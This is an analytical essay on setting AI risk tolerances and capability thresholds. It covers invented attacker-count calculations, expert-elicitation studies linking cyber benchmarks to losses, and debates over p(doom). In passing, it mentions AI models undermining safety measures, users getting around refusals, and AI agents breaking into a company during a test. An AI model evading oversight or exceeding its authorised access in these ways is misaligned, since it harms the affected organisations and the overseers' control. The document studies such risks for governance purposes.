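All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator sets a tolerance of 1% a year for an attack of a given severity. Twenty actors in the world want to carry one out, and each makes 0.1 attempts a year, or one every ten years. Together they make two attempts a year. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so the baseline risk is 2 × 0.1%, or 0.2% a year. (Multiplying like this slightly overstates the chance of at least one success, but the difference is negligible when the numbers are this small.)

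With two attempts a year, the risk reaches 1% when each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. The capability threshold is therefore the test score at which a model would raise the attackers' success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. To find it, the company needs to know how the success rate depends on the score. Suppose specialists judge that a model scoring zero leaves the success rate at 0.1%, that a model scoring 80% raises it to 2%, and that every ten points in between multiply it by the same factor, about 1.45. The threshold is then a score of about 43%. Specialists may not be able to make such judgements reliably, but the company can't turn its tolerance into a test score without some judgement of this kind.

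Now suppose the company builds a model that scores 80%. If everyone could use it freely, the risk would be 2 × 2%, or 4% a year, four times the tolerance. The company needs safeguards that deny the model's help to a share s of attempts. Denied attackers still have their unaided 0.1% chance, so the requirement is

2 × [(1 − s) × 2% + s × 0.1%] ≤ 1%

which gives s ≥ 1.5/1.9, or about 79%. In the terms of Campos and colleagues, the score of 43% is the limit on the key risk indicator, and at a score of 80% the minimum for the key control indicator is a denial rate of 79%. Every score above the threshold has its own minimum.

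If the best available safeguards deny only 60% of attempts, the company can instead calculate how capable a model it may build. That model may raise the success rate to at most 1.1%, which corresponds to a score of about 64%. If the company releases the stronger model with the 60% safeguards, it accepts a risk of about 1.7% a year, regardless of its published policy.

The number of attackers has nothing to do with the model, but the results depend heavily on it.

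| Actors | Yearly risk without the model | Success rate at the threshold | Test score at the threshold | Attempts that safeguards must deny the 80%-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 2% | 80% | none |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 61% | 53% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 43% | 79% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.25% | 24% | 92% |
| 80 | 0.8% | 0.125% | 6% | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0% | all |

With 100 actors, the baseline alone uses up the tolerance, and the company could not release any model that helped attackers at all. With 150, the risk would exceed the limit even without the model. A limit on total risk is then no longer a useful guide, which is one reason to limit the added risk instead. If the 1% applies only to the risk the model adds, safeguards have to deny 74% of attempts when there are 20 actors and 95% when there are 100.

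A limit on the increase in risk allows risk creep. If five developers may each add 1% a year, the total could rise by much more than intended, though probably by less than five percentage points, since an attacker wouldn't get the full benefit of five models in one attempt. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society accepts from AI systems, and compare it to a budget that a developer can divide among different abilities. Someone would also have to divide it among developers. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025), which describes an expert meeting to work towards standard risk tiers, it is hard to see how much each company contributes to the total because companies manage risk in different ways.

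### How uncertain the threshold becomes

The company can measure the test score quite well, but the threshold it compares the score with is calculated, and is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. Suppose the estimates of 20 actors and 0.1 attempts a year each have a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction, which would be fairly good for a question of this kind. If the two errors are independent, the total number of attempts per year is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 either way. The success rate at the threshold could then be anywhere from 0.11% to 2.4%, and the corresponding test score anywhere from almost zero to above 80%.

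At the bottom of that range, practically any helpful model crosses the threshold, while at the top, the model that scores 80% needs no safeguards. Raman and colleagues make the same point about rare and novel catastrophes, where estimates may suggest "a very broad plausible range" and no clear line. They recommend a margin of safety. But a company that wanted to be 95% confident of staying within the tolerance would have to put its threshold at the bottom of the range, where it would be almost a ban on any help.

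Best guesses also tend to put the threshold too high. Suppose the best guess is 2 attempts a year, but the true number is equally likely to be a third of that (0.67) or three times that (6). The average is then 3.3. If the tolerance limits the overall probability of an attack to 1%, the success rate at the threshold has to fall from 0.5% to 0.3%.

The multiplication also assumes independence, as it did for the reactor's pumps. Touzet and colleagues criticise published risk estimates for tending to overlook dependencies. The calculation above assumed that attackers who get past the safeguards are no better than the rest at everything else, but people clever enough to get past them may also be better at carrying out attacks. If their chance of success with the model is 4% instead of 2%, safeguards that deny 79% of attempts leave a risk of about 1.8% a year, nearly double the tolerance.

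The model may also miss whole routes to the harm. The example includes only one kind of attack, so a company that meets the tolerance has shown only that this kind is rare enough. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every scenario for a general-purpose technology, and would concentrate on the ones that contribute most to the risk. This is reasonable, but choosing those scenarios already requires some idea of how much each one contributes.

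These problems don't make the derived threshold worse than one that a company picks by judgement. A company that settles on "significant uplift" also relies on beliefs about how many attackers there are and how often they try, which may be just as wrong. The calculation makes those beliefs explicit and shows which ones matter. In the example, the company would learn that it should find out more about the number of attackers before refining its tests.

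A company that derives its threshold from a stated risk tolerance would also learn when to revise it, whereas a threshold based only on ability gives a company no reason to react to changes outside the model. Campos and colleagues want companies to monitor such changes, including growing use of language models in cybercrime and better tools for getting work out of them. If the number of actors in the example doubled to 40, the threshold would fall from a score of 43% to 24%, and a model that had been acceptable without safeguards might need them even though the model itself hadn't changed.

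### Where the two proposals part

Koessler et al. and Campos et al. agree on most of the method, and both think regulators should ideally set the tolerance. They disagree about what should happen when the estimated risk exceeds it. Suppose the company in the example can deny only 60% of attempts to its strongest model. Under Campos et al.'s framework, it must pause development until it can deny 79%. Koessler et al. would treat the 1.7% estimate as a serious warning that the board or the regulator should know about, but the company could still go ahead if other considerations outweighed it.

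They also differ about safeguards. Koessler and colleagues use the risk models to identify specific safeguards that should keep risk within the tolerance. Campos and colleagues calculate the level of protection the company needs, then let it choose how to provide it. Setting a number makes it easier to notice when protection has weakened, for example because users have found new ways around the model's refusals. But it requires a good measure of protection, and a target such as a 79% denial rate is hard to verify when successful attackers go unnoticed.

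SaferAI's stricter rule would stop a company's work based on a number that Campos and colleagues, who proposed the rule, don't think anyone can yet establish. They write that current methods are not good enough to show rigorously that a given level of control keeps the risk below the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues assess the evidence in much the same way but conclude that the number should only inform the decision.

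The strict rule commits the company to something, whereas a tolerance that only informs decisions can end up changing nothing. But the stricter the rule, the more a company gains from a favorable estimate. A developer that wants to release the 80%-scoring model without safeguards only has to argue that there are five attackers in the world instead of twenty, without disputing the tolerance or the test.

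Someone outside the company therefore needs to check the inputs. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to model the risks and that independent experts audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with a preset tolerance when deciding whether to certify a system for deployment. This arrangement would use the tolerance more directly than Koessler and colleagues currently recommend. It would also help with the split in information, since a government with intelligence on would-be attackers could supply the number of actors, which a developer can only guess.

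## Two arguments for rejecting the substitution

Developers who limit capabilities directly and researchers who would derive those limits from a risk tolerance both think a capability threshold can stand in for a limit on risk. Some critics disagree, for opposite reasons. Safety engineers complain that AI developers have dropped the numerical limits that other dangerous industries have to meet. Sceptics of AI forecasting think nobody can put a meaningful number on an AI catastrophe, so a threshold calculated from such a number is still a guess.

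### The safety engineers' objection

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the engineers' case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and write mainly about military uses of AI, such as models that help choose targets. But their criticism of how developers use the word "safety" applies to frontier AI in general.

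In their account, established fields work in a fixed order. Elected representatives, regulators and experts decide how much risk a society will accept from a technology. Analysts then express this as a numerical limit, and engineers have to show that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays within it.

Safety integrity levels are one way to turn such a limit into a requirement for engineers. In a hypothetical chemical plant, the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, and the regulator tolerates one explosion every 50,000 years. The emergency shutdown system may then fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, or 0.02% of the time, so it needs level 3.

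| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure in an emergency | Factor by which the system reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

An engineer could rate a model's refusals on the same scale. If they failed for 1 in 20 forbidden requests, they would reach only level 1, even assuming users gave up after one try. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the companies' frameworks lack such numerical targets, so outsiders can't verify that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

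Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse developers of borrowing engineers' terms and changing what the terms mean. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Regulators often rely on one when approving a system. The argument has to start from an existing target, but Google DeepMind proposed to set a target for its safeguards "based on a safety case", which Khlaaf and Myers West consider backwards. Anthropic planned to argue that its models would not autonomously undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. They object that it did not define "undermine", "autonomously" or "catastrophe", or say how unlikely these outcomes had to be.

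The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In security work, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which they then train it to avoid. Khlaaf and Myers West think the nearest established technique is stress testing, in which engineers test a system at the limits of its requirements. A general-purpose model has no such requirements, so probing it can reveal problems but can't establish that it is safe enough for a given use.

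### What they object to in capability tests

Khlaaf and Myers West also question whether capability tests measure safety at all. Engineers verify that a system meets its safety specification and validate that it does its job where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. Both steps require a particular application. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a specific design against specific requirements and have no test for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore doubt that a model's performance on puzzles or general tasks shows how well it would gather intelligence or command troops.

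They also think capability tests measure the wrong thing. Safety engineers study how a system might hurt people, including while it is doing its job, whereas a capability test measures how well it performs a task or what someone could misuse it for. Khlaaf and Myers West don't consider broad misuse a safety hazard in the engineers' sense. They accept that safety methods can improve capability evaluations, but call the evaluations "a weak substitute" for established testing.

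One of their examples is the Israeli military's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. A mistranslation can affect whom the military attacks, and the error may grow as other software uses the translation.

This is a good argument about the uses they have in mind. A model could stay below every capability threshold in every company's framework and still mistranslate a phone call with deadly results. But companies introduced the thresholds for other dangers, mainly deliberate misuse, where the established fields have less to offer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left sabotage out of its 1983 reactor safety goals because there was no basis for measuring the risk, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). It intended to keep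 the risk very low by other means. Khlaaf and Myers West are in effect asking AI developers to put a number on the risk of misuse, which the NRC did not do for sabotage.

They also call the dangerous capabilities "speculative", a claim that was easier to defend in 2025. Since then, OpenAI's Astra has reached the company's top cyber level, and during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

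### Starr's numbers

Khlaaf and Myers West take much of their history from Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate a risk, and the public, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept it. He associated leaving this decision to technical experts with autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West see AI companies taking over the same decision, including how many deaths are acceptable.

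Starr also distinguished two ways of adding up harm. The first counts only the total days of disability, so one person disabled for a year is equal to 365 people disabled for a day each. The second treats each further day as worse for the person suffering it, so the single long disability is the greater harm. Starr thought democracies mix both views, while autocracies and armies lean towards the first. A company that adopts a limit on expected deaths has chosen the first view by default.

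Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed two figures for one person's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant. The upper bound was 1 in 10,000, about the same as the routine risks people accept, and the design target was 1 in 100 million. Starr intended the gap to allow for errors in the estimate, so that a plant designed to the lower figure would very probably stay below the upper one. He also wanted the plant's operating costs to include compensation for people living nearby, who bear most of the risk.

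Khlaaf and Myers West quote the design target as 10⁻⁸, "(0.1 deaths/yr/million)". These figures disagree, since 10⁻⁸ a year is 0.01 deaths per million people. The error is already in the abstract of Starr's article, and it also appears in the NRC's history. Starr describes the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. That fits 10⁻⁸ if the minimal natural risk is one death per million people a year, and 0.1 per million if it is ten.

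The mistake does little damage to Khlaaf and Myers West's argument, and it illustrates an advantage of numbers. A reader can find a tenfold error in Starr's target with a line of arithmetic, but could not find one in OpenAI's "significantly increased likelihood" because that phrase gives no number to check.

Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr, an engineer, against letting technologists decide. He did leave the decision to others, but he was proposing limits on behalf of the electricity industry, and worked at the time for its research body, the Electric Power Research Institute. He relied heavily on the industry's self-interest, arguing that owners who want to protect an expensive plant may demand more safety than the public would. Under his proposal, the NRC would add rules for things that protect only the public, such as remote siting, and check that companies managed their plants well.

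Public deliberation about nuclear safety goals came late. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and the NRC (2025) notes that regulators accepted some remaining risk without quantifying it. The NRC's expert advisory committee drafted the first trial goals in 1980 and said that choosing the criteria was mainly a social and political task. Industry representatives, public interest groups and academics discussed the draft at a workshop in 1981. The NRC asked for public comments in 1982 and adopted goals for a trial period in 1983, 29 years after the Act.

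The experts did not agree on a number either. In a RAND Corporation report, *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Solomon and Nelson (1982) reviewed about 90 proposed criteria. They found that the proposals often differed by orders of magnitude although their justifications were equally plausible, and that none dealt adequately with uncertain data. They combined the best features into a criterion of their own but admitted that the basis for its numbers was "simple and highly subjective".

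### Applying the old targets to AI

A developer can reply that it would willingly meet a numerical target if anyone could check whether it had done so. Suppose a regulator applied Starr's figures to AI and counted all eight billion people as exposed, because an AI catastrophe could reach anyone. The upper bound would allow an average of 800,000 deaths a year, which few people would accept from any company. The design target would allow 80, or 800 if Starr meant 0.1 per million.

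If the only danger were an attack that kills a million people, an average of 80 deaths a year would mean a yearly probability of 80/1,000,000, or 1 in 12,500. By the rule of three, confirming from experience that the probability is no higher would take 37,500 years without such an attack, so nobody would know which models met the target.

The counter-reply, already raised in the OECD's account of the AI Action Summit, is that nuclear power was once new too. The dates support it. American regulators published the first method for calculating the overall risk of the type of reactor common in the United States in 1975, after numerical criteria had already been suggested. F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested one for reactor accidents in 1967, and American regulatory staff suggested in 1973 that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

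The NRC's advisory committee faced the same problem in 1979. It recognised that engineering judgement would often be the only or main basis for a decision, but thought that numerical goals could provide "important yardsticks" for that judgement. A lack of estimates is therefore a poor reason to have no target.

Before 1975, nuclear regulators relied on engineers making deliberately pessimistic assumptions about an accident, rather than estimating its probability, and checking whether the plant's protections could cope. An inability argument similarly assumes that attackers manage every other step instead of estimating the probability that they do.

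So the history that Khlaaf and Myers West rely on includes a precedent for replacing probabilities, at least for a time. An important difference is that a power company had to convince a regulator that its assumptions were pessimistic enough, while an AI company mostly chooses its own threshold, tests its own model and decides whether it has passed. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest on this point, and a regulator could change this practice before anyone has estimated a probability.

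### The objection to the probabilities

The sceptics object that the missing estimates will not become available, at least for the worst outcomes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, often called "p(doom)". They think a forecaster can justify a probability to someone who doubts it only by pointing to past cases, using a reliable theory or asking that person to trust the forecaster's judgement.

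A car insurer can estimate risk from past cases involving similar drivers, its reference class, and the estimate might vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers it picks. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

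A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much dust a large one would raise. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) gives another example. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions released it. The unknowns about AI are mostly how the technology will develop and how people will govern it, and there are no comparable equations for these.

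That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. Experienced forecasters had a median of 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Individual opinions differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who considers the probability effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is also no standard method for estimating these probabilities.

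Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate rare risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so overstates every rarer risk. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a common scoring rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

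This number depends heavily on the set-up. Only 1 question in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and luck on the other 99 hides the difference between the forecasters. If both forecasters answer the same questions, that luck cancels out. If all the questions are also about events rarer than 1%, the better forecaster gains about 0.0025 points per question on average, with a variance of about 0.0025. To be 95% sure of a lead, we then need roughly 1.645² × 0.0025/0.0025², or about 1,100 questions, which is a lot but possible. The reference class is again the harder problem, because someone who has judged a thousand rare floods and bankruptcies well has not shown any skill at judging AI catastrophes.

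Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and some forecasters start forecasting because they worry about extinction. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate.

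If they are right, deriving a capability threshold from a risk tolerance doesn't help much, because the figures behind the threshold are guesses and so the threshold is still a guess. A company that published the 43% from the earlier invented example would give readers the impression that it had been measured. Participants at the AI Action Summit similarly worried that numbers can hide the value judgements in a risk limit.

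### How far the objection reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than this application of it. They object to extinction estimates in public policy, where a government must justify its decisions to people who may reasonably disagree, but they accept that forecasts may help companies. On their view, a company could use a risk tolerance to set its own thresholds. Their objection would apply in full to a regulator that certified models by comparing a calculated risk with a tolerance, as Touzet and colleagues propose, if the calculation rested on guesses.

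The objection is also weaker for lesser harms. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and a company limiting cyber damage has far more relevant records than one limiting the risk of losing control of its models.

Another problem with p(doom), raised in a reader's comment on their essay, is that it includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. If we were sure to deflect an approaching asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect it. A risk tolerance for a model mostly avoids this problem, because the company asks how high the risk would be if it released this model with these safeguards.

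Critics have continued to attack p(doom) in 2026, but they don't all reject probability. In Breakthrough Journal, two writers known for their scepticism about environmental catastrophe claims distrust "seemingly precise" figures and want people to examine the actual pathways to disaster. This is fairly close to what developers do when they trace threat models and test for the abilities these require. The two writers take the misuse of powerful AI seriously but dismiss most extinction scenarios as far-fetched. The commentary in Homeland Security News Wire objects that talk of extinction focuses attention on how severe an outcome would be at the expense of how likely it is. It calls for separate judgements of capability, likelihood and consequence, so a capability threshold alone would not be enough.

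In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) thinks probability describes randomness better than it describes ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief that a roll will land on a star is 17%. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 67%. Someone who has to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

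Lohn's method distinguishes between experts who state the same probability of 25% but differ in how much they know. An expert with no ignorance would have a Belief and a Plausibility of 25%, while one who knows almost nothing could have a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. If the tolerance is 1%, whether a company could release a model on the second expert's view would depend on the burden of proof. A company that may release a model until there is evidence of danger could go ahead because the Belief is below 1%, but one that first has to rule the danger out could not, because the Plausibility is far above 1%.

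Lohn's alternative doesn't remove the guesswork. In one of his examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if they assign the remainder to ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if they assign it to certainty that nothing will happen. He concedes that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and recommends asking for them alongside the probability.

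### The number implied by a release

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a company relies on an estimate of the risk even if it declines to state one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where the engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing is one of the options, someone still has to choose, and rough expert judgements may be all they have to go on.

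Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, L the loss from a catastrophe and p the probability that the release causes one. If the company goes by expected value, releasing makes sense only when p × L is less than B, or p < B/L. If the benefit is $2 billion and the loss $500 billion, a company that releases the model acts as if p were below 0.4%, and one that holds it back acts as if p were above 0.4%.

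This argument shows a little less than people sometimes claim. The release implies only that p is on one side of 0.4%, and even that depends on how the company values the benefit and the loss. A company might also follow a rule, such as never releasing a model that gives novices certain help, without weighing expected values. An implied guess has no more evidence behind it than a stated one, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the argument and still refuse to base a law on p.

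The reply is more useful if the company starts from the decision. In a comment on the newsletter of Marcus, a well-known AI critic, a doctoral researcher suggests first working out the probability at which the decision would change, which is 0.4% in the example. If every specialist's estimate falls between 0.001% and 0.1%, the hundredfold disagreement doesn't matter, because all of them support the release. If the estimates run from 0.05% to 5%, the decision depends on whom the company believes. It should then look for better evidence, add safeguards until even the highest estimate is below 0.4%, or admit that it is gambling.

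Stating the number also gives other people something to dispute. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10% and gives a probability for each step of his argument. He prefers this to a phrase like "significant risk" because it makes disagreement more productive, since a critic can accept most of the steps and contest one. Carlsmith acknowledges that multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps can bias the result, but estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to go wrong.

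Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers communicate so well. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into misleading numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. The danger is smaller when a company uses the number to calculate a threshold, since the calculation doesn't depend on whether 15% feels large or small, but it returns when the company explains the threshold to the public.

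Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A second reader of their essay replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should do good in that case too. Better protection against model theft might do good in both cases, because a company has reasons to want it anyway. A rule that stops development at a certain capability probably wouldn't. It is very costly if the risk is negligible and may be essential if the risk is high, so anyone deciding whether to adopt it has to judge how likely the catastrophe is.

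## Whether a test result can be turned into a probability of harm

Several research groups have tried to estimate how much more likely a harm becomes when a model reaches a given test score. Most have studied cyberattacks, where they can start from records of past losses.

### One step of one attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study for SaferAI, asked cybersecurity experts what performance on Cybench implies for a real attack. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

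The experts imagined a criminal group breaking into a large company and considered only one step, making malicious software and getting it to work there. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without a language model. The experts then looked at five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

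They thought the models of the time would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that had mastered the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

The second range is so wide largely because the experts worked in two separate groups, which came to see the puzzles differently. Group A thought many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that a puzzle is an isolated problem while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. The published estimates for the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest team about four hours, come from five experts.

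| Expert | Group | First estimate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

The experts had five minutes to discuss each puzzle. During the discussion, the spread within group A shrank from 20 percentage points to 5 and group B came to agree exactly, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. The organisers had put colleagues in different groups and made sure each group had people from both the public and private sectors, but had not sorted people by opinion. If expert 3 had been in group B, the revised estimate might well have gone down instead of up.

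The disagreement is large enough to change a decision. Suppose this kind of attack has a baseline risk of 0.5% a year, the tolerance is 1%, and a model affects only this step. Group A's average would bring the risk to about 1.2% and group B's to about 0.7%, so the same test result would require safeguards only under group A's estimate.

Some of the disagreement came from the question, which left the experts wanting to know how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time. Two experts misunderstood the question, and the researchers excluded their answers. Murray and colleagues don't expect more puzzles of this kind to help much. They prefer tests that resemble the steps of a real attack, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

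### From one step to a yearly loss

SaferAI's full method, from Murray and colleagues, covers whole attacks and has six steps. Researchers choose scenarios, break each into quantities, and estimate those quantities for a world without AI. They then choose a benchmark for each quantity, ask experts how the quantity would change with the benchmark score, and combine the answers in a simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

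Each of the nine models calculates an expected yearly loss:

attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each make 5 attacks a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, so their victims lose $10 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups to 150, the attacks per group to 6, the chance of success to 15% and the damage per success to $250,000, the yearly loss would more than triple to almost $34 million, although none of the four figures would have doubled.

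The baseline figures come from government agencies, law enforcement, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed each model. To test one of the reviewers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities he had to judge, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about the baseline, but they tested only one reviewer, and spotting a wrong figure for existing attacks is easier than judging what a future model would change.

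The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine took part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of ability, making 50 estimates in total. For each estimate, they gave a range and their confidence that the true value lay within it. The experts then discussed their answers and went through all of them again, which takes weeks or months.

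The results for the other eight of the nine scenarios therefore depend on estimates by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, of how much language models help criminals. The model answered in turn as five invented security specialists, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Because each run uses only one expert's estimates, an expert who is pessimistic about every quantity produces some very high results. Averaging the experts' estimates first would remove those results.

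In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss, most of all for phishing by amateurs. A system that could solve everything in Cybench and in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, would raise losses considerably more. OpenAI's Astra has since reached the company's top cyber level, so the estimates for that hypothetical system are probably more relevant today. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. They present the results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

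### How far the estimates can be off

Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both human experts and a language model. The experts expected a much larger increase in the yearly loss, in places more than ten times as large as the model's estimate. The two sets of probabilities were close, within 6% on average, but the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the totals differ by a factor of ten if one estimator's figures for attackers, attacks and damage are each a little under half of the other's.

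The human estimates also had a long upper tail, and their average was above the middle half of the distribution, which happens when a few very high values pull it up. If eight experts think AI will double the losses and a ninth thinks it will multiply them by 100, the average is a factor of 13, which none of them believes. A company with a limit on expected loss would have to act on that average, which depends mostly on one expert's estimate.

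In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best systems of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss. The language model's stated reason was that immature tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the reduction comes from the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers calculate the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b as (a + 4m + b)/6. If the baseline range is 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 23.5. If the new estimate keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average drops to 10 and the expected loss falls by more than half. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline.

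The models' estimates could be too high or too low. They overstate the danger by assuming that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond with better protection. But the experts gave ranges for average damage and not for rare, enormous attacks, which probably makes the estimates too low. The calculation also ignores that more criminals are likely to join in if attacks succeed more often.

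A company that has set a risk tolerance would face two further problems. First, the nine scenarios were selected from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, so someone has to judge how much of the total risk their sum represents. Second, an expected loss does not give the probability of a disaster. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean losing $100 million every year or a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion, and a tolerance for catastrophes concerns only the $10 billion case.

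Some researchers avoid part of this problem by estimating cost instead of probability. Murray and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 12,000 AI-assisted attacks in which experts identify the steps that take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and the researchers then measure how much cheaper AI makes them. Magic has a threshold of this kind, a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but later dropped the figure. Companies can measure savings of time and money directly, which takes less guesswork than estimating a probability. But estimating harm still requires knowing how many attackers there are, because a tenfold saving matters far less if three groups in the world want to carry out an attack than if thousands do.

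### Estimates that change with the evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes building such models as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which ones influence which. Each node has a set of possible states and a probability for each state, given the states of the nodes that point to it. For example, an arrow might lead from the quality of AI-written phishing messages to the share of recipients who fall for them. When someone enters a new fact, such as a better test result, the network updates the probabilities of the connected nodes.

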